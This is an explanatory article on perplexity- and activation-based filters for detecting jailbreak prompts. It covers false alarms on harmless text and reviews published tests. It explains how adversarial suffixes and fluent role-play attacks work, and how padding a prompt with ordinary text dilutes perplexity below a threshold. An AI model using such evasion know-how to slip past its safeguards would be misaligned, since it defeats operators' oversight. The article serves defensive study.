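# Perplexity and activation filters for jailbreak detection: false alarms on harmless prompts and missed fluent attacks

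## What a jailbreak is and what a filter can measure

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt (a message to the model) written to get an answer the model was trained not to give. Companies often also add a filter, a separate program that checks each prompt and blocks those that look like attacks.

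Some filters flag abnormal inputs. They compute either how improbable a prompt's text is or how unusual the numbers inside the language model become while it processes that text. Both methods produce an outlier score, which measures how far an input lies from a set of normal examples, called the reference set. These filters can make mistakes because people send strange-looking text for good reasons and harmful requests can be very well written.

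### How a language model processes a prompt

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it then computes, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, these next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text:

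P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". As an example with invented numbers, suppose "The cat sat" is three tokens. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "sat" 0.5 after "The cat", the text has a probability of one in a thousand. If "fiscal" replaces "sat", with a probability of 0.00001, the product falls to one in fifty million. The second text is far less probable but no more dangerous.

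The model computes next-token probabilities for the user's prompt as well as for its own answer. The prompt's tokens are already known, so whoever runs the model can look up the probability it assigned to each one from the tokens before it. A filter can measure how improbable the text is from these probabilities alone.

The probabilities come out of the last step of a longer computation. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then updates that vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes each update as an addition:

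vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

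The vectors that the model computes while processing a prompt are its activations, which some papers call representations or hidden states. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so its layers output about 26 million numbers for a 200-token prompt. In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so only the vector at the last position can depend on the entire prompt. This makes the last position a natural place to measure the prompt as a whole.

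### Readable and unreadable jailbreaks

Some published definitions of a jailbreak go by the prompt's aim and others by its outcome, but neither kind mentions what the text looks like. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes a prompt meant to bypass safeguards so that the system produces harmful content. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead formalizes the attacker's task by outcome, as finding a prompt P for which a judge returns 1 after comparing the model's answer with a harmful goal. The definition by aim is more useful here because a filter on incoming prompts has to decide before there is any answer to judge.

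A jailbreak can take almost any form. One form, the adversarial suffix, is a machine-optimized string that an attacker appends to a harmful request. A search procedure picks the string's tokens for their effect on the model, and early versions ignored readability. The result is usually a run of word fragments and stray punctuation. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify this unreadability as the weakness that designers of later attacks tried to remove.

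A fluent attack is a jailbreak in ordinary readable language, such as a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a paraphrased request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call such prompts semantic jailbreaks and set two conditions. The text must be natural language about as probable as ordinary writing, and it must contain no compact stretch of tokens whose removal would stop the attack from working. A defender can hope to find the odd text of an adversarial suffix and remove it, but the harmful content of a fluent attack is the meaning of the text itself. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each harmless when read alone.

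The readability of an attack doesn't reliably show whether a machine or a person made it. NIST notes that attackers can constrain the optimization to keep the text from being too improbable. It also lists codes and ciphers among the manual methods, and these make handmade prompts look very odd. An outlier score measures only how unusual the text is, regardless of who or what produced it.

### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

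Xin and colleagues represent a deployed system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The inner filter inspects the prompt, and the outer filter inspects the model's answer. A jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both filters and the answer is still harmful. Perplexity and activation filters mostly serve as the inner filter.

In its simplest form, a filter computes a numerical score s(P) from the prompt P and flags the prompt if the score is greater than a threshold τ, which the operator sets. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a typical example that Alon and Kamfonas proposed in 2023. Their filter uses the small language model GPT-2 to compute a prompt's perplexity (roughly, how improbable its average token is) and rejects the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a preset value.

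There are four possible outcomes. Suppose that 1,000 prompts arrive, 100 of them attacks (the numbers are again invented):

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Engineers call this a confusion table or confusion matrix, and three ratios summarize it.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
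- The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Recall is calculated only from attacks, and the false-alarm rate only from harmless prompts. Precision uses both, so it also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic.

Google's machine-learning course uses spam e-mail as an everyday comparison. A missed attack is like spam that reaches the inbox, and a false alarm is like a genuine e-mail that lands in the spam folder. Both errors depend on the same threshold, which has to be chosen. According to teaching material from the Swiss university EPFL, lowering it raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so the filter misses fewer attacks but flags more harmless prompts. If a lower threshold caught 90 attacks in the example but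 also flagged 135 harmless prompts, recall would rise to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, while precision would drop to 40%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does, which the table doesn't show.

Such figures need to be compared with care because papers define them differently. Xin and colleagues call recall the "detection rate", and in one formula they use FP, which normally means "false positive", for a harmful sample that goes undetected. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) evaluates a defence that intervenes inside the model and scores it by the model's output, so garbled text counts as a success if the prompt was a jailbreak and as a false positive if the prompt was harmless. Papers also differ in what they count as an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) groups plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to hijack a model's instructions and attempts to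 extract hidden system information into a single malicious class.

The "harmless" column needs at least as much scrutiny. A false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts were tested, and an easy set makes any filter look good. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter can't score well just by reacting to the topic. This pairing is a weaker test of an outlier score, because its false alarms come from harmless prompts with unusual text.

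### Unusual text and harmful purpose

A prompt's text can be ordinary or unusual, and its purpose can separately be harmless or harmful, which gives four combinations.

| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | A request to polish a letter inviting a neighbour to lunch | A well-written request, framed as a scene for a novel, for a letter that would trick a neighbour out of her savings |
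| **Unusual text** | A crash log full of memory addresses, pasted in with the question of what went wrong | A request for the same fraudulent letter, followed by a string of word fragments and punctuation |

An outlier score measures only how unusual a prompt is. It depends on the prompt, a model and a stock of normal examples (used explicitly or through the threshold), none of which carries information about what the sender wants. Flagging unusual prompts therefore separates attacks from harmless prompts only to the extent that attacks are unusual and harmless prompts are not.

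To see how much hangs on that, imagine an outlier filter that does its own job perfectly, flagging every prompt with unusual text and no others. Its recall is then simply the share of attacks with unusual text, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts with unusual text. If 80 of the 100 attacks carry an adversarial suffix and 45 of the 900 harmless prompts are code or logs, the filter produces exactly the confusion table above. Now change the senders and leave the filter alone:

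| Prompts with unusual text | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 attacks, 45 of 900 harmless prompts | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 20 of 100 attacks, 45 of 900 harmless prompts | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 80 of 100 attacks, 450 of 900 harmless prompts | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| 5 of 100 attacks, 45 of 900 harmless prompts | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Attackers who switch to fluent prose produce the 20% recall, and a user base of programmers could produce the 50% false-alarm rate. In the last line, attacks are unusual as often as harmless prompts are, so a flag gives no information. One flagged prompt in ten is an attack, the same share as in the traffic as a whole. If attacks were unusual less often than harmless prompts, a flag would be mild evidence that a prompt is harmless. A more accurate measure of unusualness would not help, since the imaginary filter already measures it without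 error.

People with bad aims often write differently, and a filter may be able to use that difference. But researchers can vary the purpose of a prompt while keeping most of the wording the same. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each around one task. Every set contains a benign version, a malicious version, a "dual-use" version that could go either way, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Within a set, the subject area, the kind of help requested, the specificity and the complexity stay as constant as possible. The researchers matched the prompts this way because, when harmful and harmless test prompts come from unrelated sources, a model may appear to respond to intent when it is reacting to topic, wording or difficulty, and a filter may do the same.

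In those sets the wording still gives some sign of the purpose, but a prompt's wording doesn't always do so. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs the same query with a benign and a malicious scenario. One of its queries asks how to make a fire without matches. A filter that uses only the prompt cannot tell the two senders apart, whatever it measures. The study's labelling rules therefore include an "ambiguous" class for requests that could reasonably be either.

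### Improbable text, unusual activations and learned features

NIST's overview of defences mentions detectors based on perplexity, techniques that look inside the model for signs of anomalous inputs, and models trained to classify text as harmful. These correspond to three different things a filter may look for, and people easily confuse them, particularly the two that use activations.

A filter for improbable text computes a score from the probabilities that a language model, called the reference model, assigns to the prompt's tokens. The reference model can be small, old and separate from the protected model. The operator doesn't need access to the protected model's internals, or examples of attacks, except perhaps to choose the threshold.

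A filter for unusual activations takes vectors from inside a model, usually the protected one, and measures how far they lie from the vectors that a reference set of normal prompts produces. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the normal examples spread in each direction. The operator needs access to the model's internals, so the method is unavailable to anyone who rents a model over the internet without that access. Activations reflect more than the probability of the words, including much of their meaning, so this filter and a perplexity filter can disagree about a prompt. The distance is still an outlier score, however, and a prompt can produce unusual activations because of its language, format or subject.

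The remaining kind of filter learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Some of these filters use only text, such as Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify content by type of risk. Others are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes the usual way to build a probe, which is to collect public sets of benign and malicious prompts, record the model's last-layer activations for each prompt, and train the classifier to separate the two groups. A probe can use the same vectors as a distance score, but it learns a boundary between two labelled groups instead of comparing a new prompt with normal prompts only.

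The labels give the classifier information about harm, which an outlier score lacks, but they do not guarantee that it learns to detect harm itself. The classifier can learn any feature that separates the two groups. If the malicious examples are full of crime and weapons while the benign ones are about cooking and homework, vocabulary alone will separate them rather well. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls the harmless prompts that are misclassified this way "pseudo-malicious prompts". Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and one from a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. Both are in fluent, ordinary English, so an outlier filter would most likely let them through, but it would most likely also let through a thief who asked the shopkeeper's question in the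 same words.

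## Perplexity of a whole prompt

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. An ordinary 300-word e-mail is far less probable than a short line of gibberish, and a filter that used the raw product would mostly flag long prompts. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. Many adversarial suffixes can be detected because they raise this average, but enough ordinary text around a suffix can lower the average to a normal value.

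### The formula

The calculation starts with the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave it from the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and every tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 (all logarithms here are natural ones). Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n), where sᵢ = −log P(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁)

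The opening token t₀ usually gets no surprisal of its own, because no token comes before it. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling over", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | not scored | – |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| boiling | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| over | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The four surprisals add up to 8.99 and average 2.25, so the perplexity is exp(2.25), or about 9.5. The four tokens are as improbable as four tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 9.5. If "over" is replaced by "grammar", which has a probability of one in a million, the last surprisal rises to 13.8 and the average to 5.53. The perplexity is then about 251, more than 26 times as high, because one odd word greatly raises the average in such a short text.

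### How the reference model affects the score

Ordinary English has low perplexity. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 19.44 or 16.44 for a collection of Wikipedia articles, calculated with a large version of GPT-2. The figure depends on how the text is split.

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer texts must be split, and the way they are split affects the measured perplexity. Separate blocks of 1,024 tokens give a higher perplexity because the tokens at the start of each block have almost no context. Overlapping blocks give a lower one because they supply at least 512 earlier tokens wherever the text has them. A filter for long prompts has to use one of these procedures, and its threshold is valid only for that procedure.

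The threshold also depends on the reference model. Models differ in how well they predict text and how they split it into tokens, and Hugging Face warns that tokenization directly affects perplexity. A threshold of 1,000 chosen for GPT-2 may therefore be far too high or too low for a newer model, even on the same prompts.

### Dilution by ordinary text

Suppose a prompt consists of 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 very improbable ones with a perplexity of 100,000. The average surprisals of the two halves are 3.00 and 11.51. Because the halves are equally long, the average for the whole prompt is 7.25, which gives a perplexity of about 1,414. This is much lower than 50,010, the plain average of the two perplexities, because perplexity averages logarithms, which reduces the influence of very large values.

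Adding 400 more ordinary tokens to the same prompt lowers its perplexity to about 30, because the 20 improbable tokens have the same surprisals but are now only 20 out of 440. Even a small addition can matter near a threshold. With 24 ordinary tokens instead of 20, the perplexity is about 960, so a filter that rejects everything above 1,000 would let the prompt through.

Dilution also prevents false alarms, because a long letter that contains one tracking number or misspelled name keeps a normal perplexity. However, the average cannot distinguish a harmless oddity in a long text from an attack suffix. One remedy is to score stretches of the prompt separately, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) did with windowed perplexity.

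### A test on 1,407 generated attacks

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, made an early and influential test of the whole-prompt score, with GPT-2 as the reference model. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with published code for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search method that produces adversarial suffixes. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks from a public collection, all claimed to have worked on GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources:

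| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | Examples for training models to follow instructions |
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | Science and reasoning questions |
| SQuAD v2 | 11,873 | Passages, each with a question about it |
| Instructional Code Search | 10,000 | Instructional examples for Python coding |
| Puffin | 6,994 | The human side of 3,000 conversations with GPT-4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | Passages, each with a yes/no question |
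| DocRED | 998 | Passages of several sentences |

This harmless set is much broader than those used to test many filters, but two thirds of its prompts come from Tapir, so any overall false-alarm rate mostly reflects the rate on Tapir. Only Puffin, 4% of the total, consists of messages from chatbot conversations. The researchers also put a fixed English instruction before each SQuAD and BoolQ question and passage, which adds ordinary text to every prompt from those two datasets.

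Alon and Kamfonas list 33 Puffin messages that had no perplexity, including "yes", "thanks" and "continue". Each is presumably a single token, which leaves nothing to score after the opening token, and an average over zero tokens is undefined. People often send chatbots such messages, so a filter needs a separate rule for them.

Nearly 90% of the 1,407 generated attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. This figure somewhat understates the share of working attacks that the threshold catches, because the prompts include the starting points of the search, which have a row of exclamation marks where the suffix will go. These starting prompts have low perplexity because the marks are easy to predict after the first few, and they failed as jailbreaks in the researchers' tests.

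Some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through would let the attacks through too. Very short texts can easily have high perplexity. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so one extra letter takes a film review past the threshold of 1,000.

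### Adding length as a second feature

Alon and Kamfonas found a way around this by plotting perplexity against prompt length on logarithmic axes. The suffix attacks formed a narrow band, with lower perplexity in longer prompts. A harmless prompt with the same perplexity as an attack would be flagged by mistake only if its length also placed it in the band.

They therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They used LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes/no tests, such as whether the perplexity is above one value and the length below another. Together the trees can enclose a region of the plot, whereas a perplexity threshold can only divide it in two.

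This classifier learned from labelled attacks, so it no longer computes a pure outlier score, but its only inputs are still the text's perplexity and length.

To compare the filters, the researchers used the F2 score, which combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The weighting is easier to see in counts:

F2 = 5 × caught attacks / (5 × caught attacks + 4 × missed attacks + false alarms)

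One missed attack lowers the score as much as four false alarms. The invented filter from the earlier confusion table, with 80 attacks caught, 20 missed and 45 false alarms, has an F2 score of 76.2%. Alon and Kamfonas obtained these values:

| Filter | F2 score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% |
| The same two features, without the human-written jailbreaks | 99.1% |

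The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix attacks in the test and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas's table includes the four missed suffix attacks, although they write that all the missed attacks were human-written. The table covers only attack prompts, so its count of zero false positives gives no false-alarm rate for harmless ones.

The number of false alarms can be calculated from the F2 scores. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, the score is 1,775 / (1,775 + 108 + false alarms). One false alarm gives 94.2%, or 99.1% with the human-written jailbreaks removed, and no other whole number fits both published scores. So the classifier flagged one harmless prompt out of about 26,000 in the test. A filter that caught the same attacks but scored 87.2% would have had about 150 false alarms. Adding length was therefore a large improvement on this data.

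It is much less clear how far the result carries over to other traffic. The same generator produced all the suffix attacks used in training and testing. The 355 hits show that the classifier recognizes new output from a generator it was trained on, which is much easier than recognizing a new kind of suffix.

The F2 score also depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Human-written jailbreaks made up only 6% of the attacks in the test, so missing them all lowered the classifier's score by about five points. If the test had included as many human-written jailbreaks as suffix attacks, and the classifier had again missed them all, the score would have been about 55%.

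Twenty-three prompts is a small sample. A filter that caught one human-written jailbreak in eight would miss all 23 about one time in twenty. But the perplexities of the full collection of 79 suggest that the filter is unlikely to catch many of them, and a later replication confirmed this.

### Why longer attacks have lower perplexity

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a course project posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurements with GPT-2. It reproduced the perplexities of the human-written jailbreaks with a relative error of 0.2%. Most were between 20 and 60, and a few outliers reached about 150. Nearly all the reading-comprehension prompts from SQuAD were between 10 and 90. A threshold of 1,000 is far above both groups, and a threshold low enough to catch most of the human-written jailbreaks would also flag many of the SQuAD prompts.

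For the machine-made attacks, the replication used other public collections of GCG prompts. Up to about 60 tokens, its plot looked much like the original, with the same downward-sloping band. The replication attributes the band to differences in request length. Each attack consists of a readable request with low perplexity and a suffix with very high perplexity. Because the suffixes are all about equally long, the longer prompts are mostly those with longer requests, which dilute the suffix's effect on overall perplexity.

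To test this idea, the author simulated prompts without using any text at all. Each simulated prompt had a request of 14.5 tokens on average, with a perplexity of about 10, and a suffix of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of about 25,000. The whole prompt's perplexity followed from the weighted average:

log perplexity of the whole = (request length × log request perplexity + suffix length × log suffix perplexity) / total length

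For the average lengths, this gives a perplexity of about 1,730. The simulated points lay almost exactly on top of the real ones in the plot. The comparison is only visual, and the four averages were presumably chosen to resemble the data, but it still shows that averaging alone can produce the band.

The paper calls it a big assumption that the request hardly affects the suffix's probabilities. The weighted average doesn't need this assumption if the suffix is scored in its place after the request. The simulation, however, assumes that the suffix's perplexity stays roughly the same whatever the request is. That seems reasonable for a string of word fragments, at least as an approximation.

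With the simulation's average values, the formula reduces to log perplexity = 2.3 + 219 / n, where n is the total number of tokens. Only the length of the request changes from row to row here:

| Tokens in the request | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 7 | 5,200 |
| 20 | 960 |
| 50 | 166 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 500 | 15 |

Every row uses the same suffix, but a threshold of 1,000 misses the attack even when the request is only 20 tokens long, about one full sentence. Most requests in the original data were shorter than that, which helps explain why the threshold did so well there.

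The public collections also contained much longer attacks, of up to almost 2,000 tokens, whose perplexity fell more slowly with length. The formula predicts at least part of this flattening. Making a prompt a tenth longer cuts its perplexity by about 39% if it has 40 tokens, but by only about 5% if it has 400. Near 1,000 tokens, the author found it increasingly hard to tell prompts with a suffix from the same prompts with a placeholder.

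### What the length feature is worth

If the band is mostly a product of averaging, the length feature mainly helps the classifier undo the averaging. Multiplying the average surprisal by the number of tokens gives the total surprisal, and subtracting the total expected for ordinary text of that length gives the excess. In the simulation, the excess for an average attack is 219, whether the request has 7 tokens or 500. A classifier can approximate this excess from perplexity and length together, but a threshold on perplexity alone cannot.

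That is a good reason to include length, but length helps only with short prompts. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 10 also has an excess of about 220, and the perplexity of harmless texts varies far more than that. The simulation's formula gives a whole attack prompt of about 100 tokens a perplexity of about 90, the top of the usual range for SQuAD prompts. Many harmless SQuAD prompts are longer than 100 tokens, so an attack above that length with an average suffix can match them in both length and perplexity.

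The trained classifier is probably less general than the formula. Decision trees learn limits on perplexity and length from their training examples, and these examples came from one generator with suffixes of one typical length. A shorter suffix or a longer request would move an attack to a part of the plot where the training data had few or no attacks. The operator could accidentally cause a similar shift, for example by adding a fixed instruction to every prompt before scoring it.

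Some of the classifier's success could also come from differences in prompt length that have little to do with attacks. The generated attacks were a short request plus a suffix, while the SQuAD, BoolQ and DocRED prompts contained whole passages. This difference would disappear among users who write prompts as short as the attacks. Tapir and Puffin contain plenty of short prompts, so length can't explain all of the classifier's success.

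Length does not help detect human-written jailbreaks. In the replication, these jailbreaks ranged from about 50 to 1,200 tokens, and most SQuAD prompts had 100 to 800. The two groups also overlap in perplexity, so a boundary drawn around the jailbreaks would include many of the SQuAD prompts.

Later tests found the same limit with other attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on an attack with unreadable text and poorly on one with readable text. The perplexity filter that Pratap and colleagues audited on fluent attacks flagged none of 3,000 records. For the benchmark in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) chose harmless prompts to match the perplexity of fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity was close to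 chance at ranking attacks above these harmless prompts.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library uses length in nearly the opposite way. *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of filters in the library, describes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. The rule flags long prompts with low perplexity, such as an elaborate role-play in good English. A short request with an unreadable suffix scores close to zero and passes. NVIDIA also writes that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, which is true of suffix attacks but not of the prompts this rule detects best.

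On NVIDIA's own test data, the rule caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of harmless prompts. The highest value in the set, 3,419, came from a prompt labelled harmless. Many of the false alarms resembled system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), which tend to be long and well written. If one prompt in ten were an attack, only about a third of the rule's flags would be correct.

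## Scores for parts of a prompt: windows, single tokens and word pairs

A suffix that barely changes the average score of a long prompt still stands out in the few tokens it occupies, so several filters score small parts of a prompt separately. These parts range from about ten tokens down to one. Some of these filters use simple counts instead of a language model.

### Windows of about ten tokens

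A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each one and keeps the highest value. The average for each window covers only the tokens inside it, but each token's probability still depends on all the text before it, including earlier windows.

The diluted prompt from the previous section has 420 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 20 and 20 improbable ones at 100,000, so its overall perplexity is only about 30. When it is split into windows of ten tokens, 42 windows score 20 and two score 100,000, so the filter flags the prompt however much ordinary text surrounds the suffix. If the window boundaries shift by five tokens, the suffix fills one window and half of each of two others, and the highest score is still 100,000. A suffix of only ten tokens could be split evenly between two windows, giving a highest score of about 1,414. Overlapping windows avoid that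 problem but require computing more scores.

The shorter the window, the more a single unlikely token raises its perplexity. The next table compares two texts. One is harmless but contains a single token with a probability of one in a million, and the other contains the 20-token suffix. The rest of each text has a perplexity of 20, and the windows are positioned to overlap the suffix as much as possible.

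| Tokens per window | Highest score, one odd token | Highest score, 20-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 4,470 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 59 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 22 | 110 |

With one-token windows, a rare surname scores higher than the attack. Windows of 100 tokens again dilute the attack's score with the ordinary text around it. Ten-token windows leave a wide gap between the scores of the two texts, at least for a suffix of this length.

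### The 2023 test on five chat models

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed filter on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. Each model served as its own reference model, scoring the prompts sent to it. The attacks were 20-token GCG suffixes appended to requests from AdvBench, a collection of short, plainly worded harmful requests.

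The researchers used only harmful requests, the AdvBench requests without a suffix, as their reference for normal text. They set each threshold at the highest score of any of these requests or, for the windowed filter, of any ten-token window in them. Every plain harmful request therefore passed by design, and the filters only had to detect the suffixes.

The windowed filter stopped all the suffix attacks. The whole-prompt filter let 1% through on ChatGLM and none on the other models, so windows added almost nothing on such short requests. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco but only 4% on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT, so most of the prompts stopped on ChatGLM and MPT would have failed anyway.

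To count false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions that researchers use to compare chatbots. These are the shares of harmless instructions that the filters flagged:

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
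| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter flagged more than six times as many harmless instructions on Guanaco as on ChatGLM. Much of this difference probably comes from the threshold rule. The threshold is the maximum score in a collection of requests, so it depends on a single request for each model, and one unusual stretch of text can raise it. That could explain why windows reduced false alarms on ChatGLM and MPT, even though scoring a prompt in windows usually creates more chances for some part of it to exceed the threshold.

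The choice of reference set also affects false alarms. AdvBench requests are similar to one another, mostly short commands in plain English, while ordinary users ask for a wider range of things. An ordinary instruction can score above the AdvBench maximum just because it contains a formula or a list of names. The researchers considered it untenable for a filter to drop one harmless query in ten. They thought the filter would be more useful where a flag leads to a further defence instead of a refusal.

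They also set the optimizer of the time to favor probable suffixes, and its attacks lost most of their effect. They left open whether this weakness would last, since better optimizers might appear.

Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a filter for assistants that read outside material, such as e-mail. The filter scores only the text that an attacker could have written, here the retrieved message, so the user's request can't dilute the score or cause a false alarm. The extra computation can be close to zero if the filter uses the protected model's own probabilities. The report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity. A windowed filter can pick up even short pieces of such text. Because it keeps only the highest window score, each added window is also another chance of a false alarm.

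### Labelling single tokens

A fixed window works best when its length suits the suffix, but the operator doesn't know the suffix's length in advance. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that infers the length from each prompt. The method labels every token as normal or part of an attack, and favours labels that form long unbroken runs.

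The method assumes that normal tokens follow the reference model's probabilities. It treats attack tokens as random draws from all V printable tokens in the vocabulary, each with a probability of 1/V. This is a crude picture of an optimized suffix, as the researchers acknowledge, but it gives each label a cost. The method then picks the labelling with the lowest total:

total cost = sum of token costs + λ × number of label changes

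- A token labelled normal costs its surprisal.
- A token labelled attack costs log V + μ.

The number λ sets the price of switching between labels, and μ sets how readily the method suspects an attack. The default settings were λ = 20 and μ = −1. With 50,000 printable tokens, an attack label then costs about 9.8, so it saves money only on tokens with a surprisal above that. Some invented cases show what follows:

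| Stretch of text | Saving from the attack label | Cost of label changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare surname in mid-prompt, surprisal 16 | 6.2 | 40 | Normal |
| Eight tokens at the end, surprisal 13 each | 25.6 | 20 | Attack |
| The same eight tokens in mid-prompt | 25.6 | 40 | Normal |
| Thirteen such tokens in mid-prompt | 41.6 | 40 | Attack |

A stretch in the middle of a prompt needs two label changes, one at each edge, but a stretch at the end needs only one. The method is therefore more sensitive at the end, where attack suffixes are. It is equally sensitive to a harmless list of unrelated words that a language student pastes there.

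The switching penalty also keeps a suffix from being split. If one token inside a long suffix is quite predictable, with a surprisal of 2, labeling it an attack token adds 7.8 more to the total penalty than labeling it normal. Switching to normal and back would add 40, so the token keeps its attack label.

When λ is zero, the method labels each token separately and flags any with a probability below about 1 in 18,400. When λ is very high, all tokens must share one label, so the method becomes a whole-prompt filter with a perplexity threshold of 18,400. A sensible λ lies between these extremes and depends on how long the attacks are likely to be. Hu and colleagues exclude the first token because it often caused false alarms.

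A second version of the method weighs all possible labellings and returns probabilities. For a request for a plan to steal from a charity, it gave a probability of 0.99997 that the prompt contained no adversarial string. Adding an adversarial suffix to the same request lowered that probability to about 10⁻²⁷. Both results are correct about the string, but the request is harmful with or without it.

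The researchers tested both versions on 107 harmful requests with a GCG suffix and 107 natural-language queries from the same source without one. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was enough to classify all 214 correctly. Finding the exact tokens was harder. With the default settings, the basic version labelled 98% of the suffix tokens as attack tokens, and 89% of the tokens it labelled that way belonged to a suffix. For the small GPT-2, tuning the settings to the reference model raised the 89% to 99% and lowered the 98% to 96%. The tuned figures probably overstate performance slightly, since the researchers chose the settings to maximize overlap with the true suffixes.

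The perfect score for whole prompts needs more caution. Zero false alarms in 107 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, even for similar harmless traffic. The prompts were short, plain English queries without the variety that caused false alarms on AlpacaEval, so the test gives little idea of how often a programmer would trigger false alarms. It does show that the method can locate a GCG suffix, which helps an operator see why a filter flagged a prompt.

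### Surprisal minus entropy

A token can have high surprisal simply because many continuations were possible. After "The winner of the raffle is Mrs", any particular surname is improbable, but some surname has to follow. The course project *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* corrects for this by subtracting the entropy, which is the average surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply before the next token is known:

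entropy = sum over all tokens of (probability × surprisal)

score = (surprisal − entropy) / log V

V is the size of the whole vocabulary. Dividing by log V puts most scores between −1 and 1, which makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare.

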